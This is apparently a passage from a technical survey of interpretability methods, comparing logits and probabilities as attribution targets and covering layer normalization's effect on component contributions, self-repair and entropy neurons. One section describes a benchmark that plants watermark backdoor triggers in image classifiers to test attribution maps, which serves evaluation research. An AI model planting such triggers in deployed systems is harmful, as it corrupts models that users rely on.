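Ancona and colleagues also explain why the log-odds column never changes. They test whether a method's scores for any n features add up to the change in output when those n features are removed together. Removing one feature at a time passes this test for n = 1, and Integrated Gradients passes it when n is the total number of features. In the example, 0.018 is the change from removing one feature, and the two scores of 0.25 add up to the change from removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied pass for every n only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact. When the model does behave linearly, the methods all give the same scores, as they do in the log-odds column.

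The same trade-off appeared when they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero. Removing pixels in order of their individual effects had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect.

### Integrated Gradients on logits and probabilities

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients from inputs where the output has not yet flattened. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a target F, the score of feature i is

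IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. In one of their examples, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output.

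Completeness holds for any target, but how the total is split among features can depend on the target. If features A and B raise the log-odds equally and at the same time, each gets half of the total whether the target is log-odds or probability. Suppose instead that A adds 4 to the log-odds during the first half of the path and B adds 5 during the second half. With log-odds as the target, B ranks higher. With probability as the target, the ranking depends on where the path starts. If it starts at log-odds of 0, A gets 0.482 and B gets 0.018. If it starts at −9, A gets 0.007 and B gets 0.493. This happens because most of the credit for a change in probability goes to the feature that acts while the probability is in its middle range.

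With more than two classes, the rivals also influence the result all along the path. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the softmax that an attention head uses to divide its attention among tokens, and the same mathematics applies to output probabilities. If cause k adds a_kj to logit j and the logits grow in proportion from zero, its score for class c is

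IGₖ = ∫₀¹ p_c(t) (a_kc − Σⱼ pⱼ(t) a_kj) dt

The sum is the cause's average effect on all the logits, weighted by the probabilities at that point of the path. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) could come from one cause that adds (3, 3, 0) and another that adds (−1, −2, 0). Their scores are 3 and −1 for the first class's logit, and 0.274 and 0.058 for its probability. The second cause lowers the first class's logit by 1 but lowers the logit of the next most probable class by 2, so its score is negative for the logit and positive for the probability.

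Explaining logits does not eliminate saturation, because a network's logits can flatten too. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tracked the correct class's logit along the integration paths for 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In an Inception-v3 network, the logit completed 90 percent of its rise in the first 28 percent of the path, on average. The rest of the path accounted for 10 percent of the total attribution, but its attribution map was about 2.5 times as large as the map from the first 28 percent, measured by the square root of the summed squares. The map's large positive and negative scores mostly canceled when added together, which kept the total small.

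The flat stretch also seems to make the map worse. In a test that removed pixels in order of importance, maps from the steep stretch scored 0.284, complete maps 0.249 and maps from the flat stretch 0.157 (higher is better). The order was the same for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise reports that gradients from the flat stretch are low quality and proposes concentrating on the stretch where the logit rises.

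Switching to probabilities might help, since the factor p(1 − p) suppresses gradients where the network is nearly certain. But Miglani and colleagues point out that it can also amplify gradients from the flat stretch of the path if the probability settles at a lower value. The effect is worst for a photograph whose probability levels off near 0.5, where the factor is largest. Their derivation leaves out the gradients of the rival classes. When these are included, p(1 − p) multiplies the weighted contrast between the class's logit gradient and its rivals', instead of the class's logit gradient alone. Changing the target therefore changes both what the class is compared with and how much weight each part of the path gets.

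Lerma and Lucas favor probabilities as the target for path methods, but one can also keep the target and change the path. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame much of the noise in the maps on the straight-line path, which introduces an image's broad structure and fine detail at the same rate. Their path introduces the broad structure first, and they report cleaner maps.

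### Shapley values in log-odds and in probability

For A and B, the Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Whichever feature comes first raises the probability by 0.482, and the other raises it by 0.018, so each gets a credit of 0.25, although neither feature has that effect in either order.

If the features simply add up in log-odds, the two units rank them identically from most positive to most negative. A feature with a larger effect on the log-odds raises the probability by more in every context where one could add either. The rankings can differ when features interact. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and three features behave as follows:

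- C always adds 6.
- A adds 2, but only if C is absent.
- B adds 3, but only if C is present.

| Feature | Shapley value in log-odds | Shapley value in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.190 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.001 |
| C | 6.5 | 0.308 |

B is more important than A in log-odds but has almost no importance in probability, because B acts only after C has raised the probability to 0.998. A gets substantial credit for what it would do without C, although removing A from the full input changes nothing. The log-odds values also cannot be converted into probabilities one feature at a time, because a change of 1.5 in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts at different starting points.

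The attribution method matters as well as the unit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which is the smaller one along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each number half. They call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. They also warn that Shapley calculations use mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like the training data. When the explained output is a probability, much of the credit may come from these mixtures, since a network may be uncertain about them.

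Fixing the order in advance avoids the averaging but makes the first sufficient cause look decisive. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a token's final probability among the layers of a language model. It reads a probability from the residual stream at each chosen layer and credits the layer with the increase since the previous reading, so the credits add up exactly. In an answer about the capital of Vietnam, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's layer 12 received 0.959 of the probability for "capital". By the same rule, if one layer wrote A and the next wrote B, they would receive 0.482 and 0.018. The exact sum does not show that the first layer matters more. Nguyen proposes checking the method by disabling layers but does not report results from such tests.

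### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching measures the effect of a component inside a network by replacing its activity with activity from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and save its internal activations. The right answer is "Mary".
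2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one attention head its saved activation from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves back toward "Mary".

Researchers can also do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into the clean run. Either way, they need a metric. The main options are the probability of "Mary", its log-probability, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution of next-token probabilities is from the clean run's, and it is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

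The choice of metric can reverse a finding about where a model stores information. An influential hypothesis held that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the total patching effect at that token with the total at the subject's middle tokens, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 0.77 times measured by logit difference. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect on both metrics.

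Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logit differences suit the way transformers work. Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, so apart from layer normalization, it adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name raises the logit difference between "Mary" and that name by 1 whatever the other heads do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on those heads. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

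### Missed and invented negative contributions

Heads that lower the model's preference for the right answer are especially easy to miss when the target is probability. Earlier researchers had found two such heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number). In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs with swapped names, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected because their threshold for negative heads was −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean effect. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither head. With the logit difference, they detected both heads in both experiments.

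Patching in the other direction has a similar problem when the probability is close to 1. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and the clean run gives "Mary" log-odds of 4, or a probability of 0.982. The table shows the effect of canceling a helpful head that adds 2 to the log-odds or a harmful head that subtracts 2.

| Metric | Change after canceling the helpful head | Change after canceling the harmful head |
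|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | +2 |
| Log-probability | −0.109 | +0.016 |
| Probability | −0.101 | +0.016 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | +0.073 | +0.020 |

The heads are equally strong, but the harmful one looks about seven times weaker in log-probability. Any departure from the clean run increases KL divergence, so it detects both heads but doesn't show which one helps and which one harms. One benefit, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that KL divergence penalizes a proposed circuit for leaving out harmful heads, an omission that can make the circuit seem to explain all of a model's performance on other metrics. The drawback is that KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the task.

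Metrics can also make a component look harmful when it is not. A head that raises only the logit of a third name lowers the probability and log-probability of "Mary", even though it does not affect the logit of "Mary" or the choice between "Mary" and "John". The logit difference is unaffected by that head, but it can be misleading in other cases. Suppose the logits of "Mary", "John" and "the" are 2, −2 and 2, and a patch adds 1 to "Mary" and 2 to "John". The logit difference falls from 4 to 3, which makes the patch look harmful. But the probability of "Mary" rises from 0.50 to 0.71, because almost all the remaining probability was on "the", whose logit did not change.

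A patch can produce a false positive by disrupting the model. In a corrupted run, "John" usually has a high logit, so a disruption that pushes all the logits closer together increases the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the individual logits or log-probabilities. They suggest computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ.

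No metric can fully correct for a bad intervention. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name, head 0.10 appeared harmful under probability and KL divergence, and it also had a negative, though smaller, score under logit difference. Other evidence shows that this head helps by detecting the repetition. The noise had probably disrupted its normal behavior, because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy tokens directly.

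Redundancy inside the network is another limit. If a main head adds X to a logit, disabling it may activate a backup head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 0.7X, so disabling the main head would lower the logit by only about 0.3X. This resembles the example of A and B, but switching to log-odds does not reveal the missing effect because the network's own response hides it, not the flattening of softmax.

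Later work mostly keeps the preference for logits but adds little new experimental evidence for it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) repeats the advice to use logit differences and relies on Zhang and Nanda for the problem with negative components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits because gradients through the final softmax vanish for confident predictions, and leaves probabilities to future work. *Every Component Is a Lookup* computes attributions from logits but checks them by changing input tokens and measuring probabilities, because a token's raw logit can rise while its probability falls. Using probabilities for the check is sensible because it concerns the model's actual predictions.

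### A test with planted triggers

Most comparisons of attribution maps lack a known correct answer. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues create one by planting a backdoor. They add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and label those images with a class of their choice. A network trained on this data assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. On ImageNet, the trigger worked on 99.8 percent of images, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 72.4 to 71.7 percent.

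Because the trigger causes the wrong classification, a good attribution map should highlight it. Yang and colleagues replaced each map's highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the original image. They measured how often the network still chose the planted class and how much of the trigger the selected pixels covered. They tested nine methods on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), a set of German traffic signs (43 classes), and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

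Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and other path methods did better when they explained logits. For methods based on gradients at or near the input, logits were better for locating the trigger, but neither target was consistently better when the measure was how often the network still chose the planted class. Yang and colleagues found the same preferences whether they measured the recovery in logits or in probabilities, so the preferences do not seem to result from using the same unit for the explanation and the test.

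The results for Grad-CAM and path methods are the reverse of Lerma and Lucas's advice. Grad-CAM's result makes sense because a small gradient changes only the scale of its map, while explaining the probability removes evidence common to all classes. The result for path methods is harder to explain. The probability may rise over only a short part of the path, so that just a few of the 50 or so gradients determine the map. The benchmark covers only networks with planted triggers, so the result may not hold for path methods in general.

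The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability more evenly over more classes. That explanation is doubtful for images with a trigger, because the network probably gives most of the probability to the planted class however many classes there are. The gap may instead narrow because the gradients of the other classes' logits cancel in the weighted average when there are many of them, leaving mainly the gradient of the planted class's logit. The three datasets also differ in image size, and the ImageNet network was deeper, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

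According to the paper's main text, path methods explained logits in the later experiments that rank the methods, but according to the appendix they explained probabilities. This discrepancy does not affect the direct comparison of the two targets. Yang and colleagues left out Shapley values and methods that remove parts of the image, partly because they take a lot of computation, so the benchmark does not show which target works better for those methods.

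## How layer normalization changes a component's apparent contribution

The case for explaining transformers through logits rests on the idea that each attention head and MLP layer adds a fixed amount to every logit. That would be true if the final normalization always divided by the same number. Apart from the bias, a token's logit is

z = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₘ) / s

Here w is the token's weight vector (with the gains and centering merged into it), each c is the vector that one component wrote to the residual stream, and s is the normalization scale. Removing a component removes its term from the sum and also changes s, which divides all the other terms.

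### Two measures of a contribution

Write r for the final residual stream, c for one component's output and s(v) for the scale that the model would compute from a vector v. The component's direct effect is the logit with the component minus the logit without it:

DE(c) = w·r / s(r) − w·(r − c) / s(r − c)

Direct logit attribution approximates this by keeping the original scale:

DLA(c) = w·c / s(r)

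Both measures hold the outputs of all later components at their original values. If a head matters only because later heads use what it wrote, neither measure will show its effect.

Direct logit attribution needs only one dot product per component, and its values add up exactly to the logit. But in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that its average error was about half the size of the direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) instead use "direct effect" for the version with the original scale, which Baroni and colleagues call direct logit attribution.

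### A component that acts only through the scale

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and layer normalization divides the stream by its length. The final stream is (3, 4), and the token's logit depends only on the direction of the second coordinate, so the token's weight vector is w = (0, 1). The stream's length is 5, so the logit is 4/5 = 0.8.

One component wrote (3, 0) and another wrote (0, 4). The first component's direct logit attribution is 0/5 = 0, which suggests that it has no effect on this token. Without it, however, the stream is (0, 4), the length is 4 and the logit is 1.0. Its direct effect is therefore −0.2. (RMSNorm divides by the length over √2 in this case, so both logits would be 1.41 times as large.)

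All of the increase is in the second component's term, which rises from 0.8 to 1.0 even though that component still writes (0, 4). Someone comparing the two runs with direct logit attribution might conclude that the second component had become more active.

The approximation can also attribute part of a logit to a component whose removal has no effect. If the same stream (3, 4) included a component that wrote (0.6, 0.8), its direct logit attribution would be 0.8/5 = 0.16. Removing it leaves (2.4, 3.2), which has a length of 4, so the logit is still 3.2/4 = 0.8. The component points in the same direction as the whole stream, so removing it changes only the stream's length, which normalization divides out.

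Subtracting one token's logit from another's does not solve the problem, because it cancels a shift common to both logits but not a change of scale, which multiplies the difference. If a second token has the weights (0, 0.5), its logit is 0.4, and so is the difference between the two tokens' logits. Removing the component that wrote (3, 0) raises the difference to 0.5, even though that component's direct logit attribution is zero for both tokens.

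### What the derivative removes

Doubling the residual stream does not change its normalized value, because only its direction matters. A change parallel to the stream, which only lengthens or shortens it, therefore has no effect on any logit. For normalization by length, with u = r/‖r‖ as the stream's direction, the gradient of the logit is

∇z = (w − (w·u) u) / ‖r‖

The subtracted term is the part of w that is parallel to the stream. Removing it from the weights has the same effect as removing the parallel part of every change to the stream. Layer normalization's centering also removes any change that adds the same amount to all coordinates.

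Multiplying the gradient by a component's output gives an estimate of its direct effect:

∇z·c = DLA(c) − z (c·r / ‖r‖²)

The fraction c·r/‖r‖² is the component's share of the stream's length. The shares of all components add up to 1. In the example, the component that wrote (3, 0) has a share of 9/25 = 0.36 and the other has 0.64. When the logit is positive, a component gets positive credit only if its share of the logit exceeds its share of the length.

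| Component | Direct logit attribution | Direct effect | Gradient times component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote (3, 0) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.288 |
| Wrote (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The gradient correctly shows that the first component lowers the logit, but it overstates the effect because the slope changes as the component shrinks and reaches zero when the component is gone.

Only direct logit attribution adds up to the logit. The direct effects don't, because each removal changes the divisor for the component that remains. The gradient credits add up to zero for every token and every input, because the shares of the length add up to 1, which makes the total z − z. Softmax derivatives add up to zero for a similar reason, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, much as rescaling the stream leaves the normalized output unchanged.

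### Self-repair through the final normalization

Removing a component often lowers the logit by less than the component's direct logit attribution, which is the amount the logit would fall if nothing else in the model responded. McGrath and colleagues measured both quantities for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, this had a smaller effect than the layer's direct logit attribution. They had expected the effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer could also disrupt later layers.

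They traced much of the gap to other layers compensating for the ablated one, which they named the Hydra effect. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after they ablated an earlier attention layer. Normalization alone cannot explain this, because a smaller scale would have raised every layer's contribution by the same percentage, and most of the other attention layers hardly changed.

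Rushing and Nanda found that normalization does explain part of this self-repair. They studied individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct logit attribution. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

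They had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLP layers. But self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, which have no heads or MLP layers after them, because in Pythia the attention and MLP parts of a block run side by side. Only the final normalization could be responsible. For such a head, with s as the original scale and s′ as the scale after the ablation, they derive

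Δz = (s/s′ − 1) z + (s/s′) ΔDLA

The first term rescales the original logit, and the second rescales the change in the head's output. If s′ is smaller than s and the original logit is positive, the first term raises the logit.

A small change of scale can matter because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation removes that contribution. If s/s′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalization offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5. If the scale falls by 5 percent, the two terms cancel and the head appears to have no effect. If it falls by more, ablating the head raises the logit even though its contribution was positive. A 5 percent fall is realistic, since Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M reduced the stream's length by about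 that much.

Rushing and Nanda subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary, so the first term excludes the rescaling of a shift common to all logits. By their formula, if the ratio is 1.02, rescaling alone widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits.

To see how often the scale falls, they ablated one head, number 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, on a million tokens of text. They kept the 2 percent of tokens where its direct logit attribution was highest and compared three kinds of ablation:

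| What replaces the head's output | Share of selected tokens with s/s′ above 1 |
|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) | 90.66% |
| Its average output (mean ablation) | 98.75% |
| A vector of zeros (zero ablation) | 100% |

Rushing and Nanda picked this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages don't describe heads in general. The percentages also depend on the choice of tokens. When a head strongly predicts the correct token, other components are probably writing in similar directions, so the head's output accounts for a large share of the stream's length and removing it shrinks the scale. A vector from unrelated text restores some of that length, which may be why resample ablation gave the lowest figure.

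For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. However, the abl(ation) methods do not always differ this way. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two methods for one head, but all three had similar effects for another.

### How much self-repair comes from normalization?

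The paper estimates "around 30%" but describes this figure in two ways. The introduction and discussion present it as a share of self-repair, while the results section and an appendix present it as a share of the head's direct logit attribution. These shares can be very different. If a head contributes 1.0, later components restore 0.3 and normalization restores another 0.3, then normalization accounts for 30 percent of the head's contribution but half of the self-repair.

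The calculation supports the second description. For each token, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair, attributed the remainder to normalization, and divided that remainder by the head's original direct logit attribution. They clipped the resulting shares to between 0 and 100 percent because the unclipped values were too extreme to be useful.

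Limiting the shares this way can create a positive average out of noise. Two tokens with shares of −100 and 100 percent average zero, but they average 50 percent once the negative share is set to zero. Rushing and Nanda call the figure a "directional metric" and warn against treating it as precise. They also suggest it could mean that in about 30 percent of cases, the self-repair from normalization is larger than the head's whole contribution. The evidence that normalization causes self-repair is strong, since it includes heads followed only by normalization, but the 30 percent figure shouldn't be used to correct the results of an ablation.

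The finding also means that the part of self-repair caused by normalization does not require backup mechanisms learned in training, which Rushing and Nanda had first assumed were responsible. This part occurs because the ablation reduces the number that normalization divides by.

### Frozen scales in attribution graphs

Frozen normalization treats the scale as a constant, usually its value from the original run. Direct logit attribution does this for the final normalization, and other methods do it for every normalization in the network.

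Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use it to draw attribution graphs, which show how internal features of a language model lead to one output on one prompt. They first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that reproduces the layers' outputs from a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For the prompt under study, they then:

1. add the substitute's errors back as constants, so that its outputs match the original model's;
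2. fix the attention patterns at their original values;
3. fix all the normalization denominators;
4. compute how much each active feature adds to the input of each later feature and to the output logits.

Each edge in the graph represents a linear effect when everything else, including the layer normalization denominators, is held fixed. The input to a feature, before its activation function, is then the sum of its incoming edges. If the denominators weren't fixed, each edge would depend on every other component that wrote to the residual stream.

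The resulting model reproduces every activation and logit exactly on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may use a different mechanism from the original model. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. To check the graphs, they disabled features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is reasonably good, but the test combines errors from several sources, so it doesn't show how much freezing the denominators reduces accuracy.

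Freezing the attention patterns can hide how a model reached its answer. In the paper's example, a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to the token "B", but not how it found that 1945 was the right year. Frozen denominators can also hide a mechanism. The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. They cite a conjecture that this growth makes room for new information. A layer can write something much larger than an old vector instead of erasing that vector by writing its negative. The larger denominator then makes the old vector's contribution small.

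In the two-coordinate example, suppose an early layer wrote (3, 0), a later layer wrote (0, 4), and a feature reads the first coordinate after normalization. The later layer reduced the feature's input from 1.0 to 0.6. With the denominator frozen at 5, the graph shows an edge of 0.6 from the early layer and 0 from the later one. These edges add up to the correct input, but they don't show that the later layer weakened the signal. If models commonly discard information this way, freezing the denominators hides part of the computation that the graph is supposed to explain.

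### Relevance rules for normalization layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has to pass credit backward through every normalization layer without changing the total, a requirement called conservation.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that multiplying gradients by inputs violates this requirement in layer normalization. The credit that survives one normalization layer is

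ε / (ε + Var(x))

times the credit that entered it. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 survives. This is the zero in the last column of the earlier table, with ε keeping it from being exact. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed gradient scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant and divide the credit according to the remaining linear operation, the centering. In code, one call per normalization layer stops the gradient from passing through the divisor. For the stream (3, 4), the gradient becomes (0, 0.2) instead of (−0.096, 0.072). Multiplying it by the stream gives (0, 0.8), whose entries sum to the logit. At the final layer, the rule therefore gives the same result as direct logit attribution.

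Ali and colleagues tested this rule on nine datasets, both alone and together with a rule that treats attention weights as constants. Starting from an empty input, they added words or other parts of the input in order of relevance and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under this probability curve for five of the datasets. A larger area is better.

| Dataset | Gradient times input | Attention rule only | Normalization rule only | Both rules |
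|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalization rule. The rule alone beat gradient times input on all nine datasets, and did so again in a second test that removed the least relevant parts first.

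These results are stronger evidence for freezing because the test ran the altered inputs through the ordinary model, which recomputed every scale. Explanations with frozen scales still predicted the effects of adding whole words better than exact gradients did. But the experiment did not compare freezing with a method that recomputes the scale for each removal, so it shows only that freezing predicts these effects better than a plain gradient does.

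Later methods mostly still treat the divisor as a constant. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) changed the treatment of attention in *AttnLRP* so that credit also flows through the softmax that produces the attention weights. They let a constant term absorb some of the credit there, because softmax returns nonzero values even when all its inputs are zero. RMSNorm returns zero for a zero input, so they accept Ali and colleagues' view that its inputs should receive all the credit. An ordinary first-order expansion of RMSNorm at the current input would instead assign almost all the credit to the constant term, because the gradient credits add up to nearly zero.

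A common version of the rule passes each coordinate's credit through the normalization unchanged. For RMSNorm this is the same as freezing the divisor, since with a frozen divisor each output depends on only one input. For layer normalization it also ignores the centering. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) justifies this rule by assuming that normalization preserves feature attribution and modifies only the scale of the activations. It is roughly true that normalization modifies only the scale, but this doesn't imply that it preserves attribution. In the (3, 4) example, one component changes the logit only through the scale, and the rule gives it no credit.

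In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) state the trade-off more explicitly. They describe holding the standard deviation constant as a simplifying assumption that lets contributions add up to the logit. Gradient methods do not need this assumption, but they explain the logit's derivatives instead of its value.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends relevance propagation to vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. Nishankar and colleagues warn that if one normalization layer runs without the rule, the credit for each token adds up to exactly zero, and the software reports no error. This can easily happen with timm, a popular library of vision models, because a change to a parent class has no effect on some of the normalization classes that inherit from it. They added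 a check that stops the program if any normalization runs without the rule.

The usual quality tests can miss the fault. A map whose values add up to zero still has a highest point, and that point can fall on the object in the photograph. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also check whether the scores add up to the explained logit. This check can catch programming errors, but it can't show that the scores are right. Direct logit attribution passes it in the (3, 4) example while giving 0 to a component whose removal changes the logit by a quarter.

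### Whether to freeze the scale

Freezing the scale is appropriate for measuring what a component wrote. The model used the original scale, as McGrath and colleagues point out, so w·c/s(r) is part of the logit it produced. Freezing also doesn't require choosing a replacement for the component's output. The direct effect measured by removing a component differs from the one measured by substituting its average output or its output on another text, partly because the replacements have different lengths.

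Predicting what would happen without a component requires recomputing the normalization scale, because the model would recompute it. If disabling a head raises the logit from 0.8 to 1.0 only by changing the scale, a calculation that freezes the scale predicts no change. For the same reason, a direct logit attribution of zero doesn't show that a component is unimportant, since the component may still affect the logit through the scale.

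The strongest objection to recomputing the scale is that ablation can give the stream a length it would never normally have, so the new scale may reflect the ablation more than the component's role. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing normalization during the experiment. Freezing also creates an unusual state, though. After normalization by length, the stream always has length 1, but removing (3, 0) with the divisor frozen at 5 produces (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8. Later layers would then receive inputs of a size that never occurred in training. Using a realistic replacement and recomputing the scale seems safer when the aim is to predict behavior.

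Shapley values allow the scale to be recomputed and still give contributions that add up. If an empty stream has a logit of 0, the component that wrote (3, 0) changes the logit by 0 when it is added first and by −0.2 when it is added second, for an average of −0.1. The other component averages 0.9, and the total is 0.8. But with hundreds of components this takes many more calculations, most of which involve partial streams that the model would never produce.

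For the final normalization, there is little reason to report only one measure, because computing the direct effect takes one extra normalization and dot product per component and doesn't require rerunning the model's later components. Reporting it next to the direct logit attribution separates what the component wrote from its effect on the scale. For normalizations deeper in the network, an exact answer requires rerunning all the later layers, which is why attribution graphs and relevance methods freeze them. A large gap between the two measures at the final layer can also identify components that act mainly through the scale, as some neurons that regulate a model's confidence appear to do.

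## Neurons that change confidence without favoring a class

A neuron, one unit of an MLP layer, adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation to the residual stream. Some neurons in language models act mainly through the normalization scale, like the component that wrote (3, 0) in the previous section's example. These neurons can change the probability of every token without favoring any token through their own weights.

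### How one neuron flattens the distribution

Suppose the final residual stream has length 10, the model normalizes it by length, and the logits of three classes are (4, 2, 0). A neuron in the last MLP layer then becomes active.

1. The neuron adds a vector of length 17.3, perpendicular both to the rest of the stream and to every class's weight vector. The numerators of the logits don't change.
2. The stream's length grows to √(10² + 17.3²) = 20, so the normalization scale doubles.
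3. All the logits halve, to (2, 1, 0), and so do the differences between them.
4. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.665 instead of 0.867. The second class rises from 0.117 to 0.245 and the third from 0.016 to 0.090.

The order of the classes stays the same. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. It would be 1.10 if all three probabilities were equal. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 has the same effect because it also halves every logit.

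If the final normalization has a learned bias, the bias's contribution to the logits does not shrink. A very large vector would then push the output toward the distribution the bias alone produces, instead of toward equal probabilities.

### From unusual weights to a mechanism

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across neurons of this kind while running GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but the logit lens turned those weights into nearly uniform distributions over tokens. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by intervening on the neurons.

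In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found such neurons by looking for large weights, which should survive weight decay only where they are useful. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, the neuron with the 15th largest weights had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at increasingly high values, the normalization scale and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron. A neuron one layer earlier, which writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886), lowered both the scale and the entropy.

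Gurnee and colleagues warn that fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not what the model uses it for. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. This could happen if the residual stream already contained a vector in the opposite direction, because the neuron would first cancel that vector and reduce the stream's norm.

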